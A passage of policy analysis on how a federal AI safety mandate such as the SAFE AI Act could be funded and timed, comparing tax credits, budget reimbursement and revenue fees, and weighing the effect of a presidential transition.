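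A tax credit can continue for years without an annual vote, and the companies that receive it will defend it, so a badly designed credit would last too. Reimbursement from annual budgets is the most fragile arrangement. If Congress provided only 40 cents on the dollar, roughly what the FCC could first offer phone companies for replacing Chinese equipment, each developer in the example would receive $100 million and have to find the other $150 million. That $150 million is 3 percent of the small developer's revenue. The mandate would continue only if the law required compliance whether or not the money arrived.

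Congress may divert money from a fee on AI revenue to other purposes. It took part of the air passenger fee to reduce the deficit, and a fee on a $200 billion industry would be at least as tempting. An independent fund would offer some protection, but a later Congress could change the law.

The timing of a federal mandate may matter as much as its funding. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those rules would begin around the end of 2028, weeks before a new president took office. Developers would have little reason to start expensive buildings if they expected the next administration to drop the requirement. Once they had built them, they would have a reason to defend the requirement, since repeal would let new competitors avoid a cost that existing developers had already paid.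 Early deadlines for building plans and chip orders would give developers that reason sooner.
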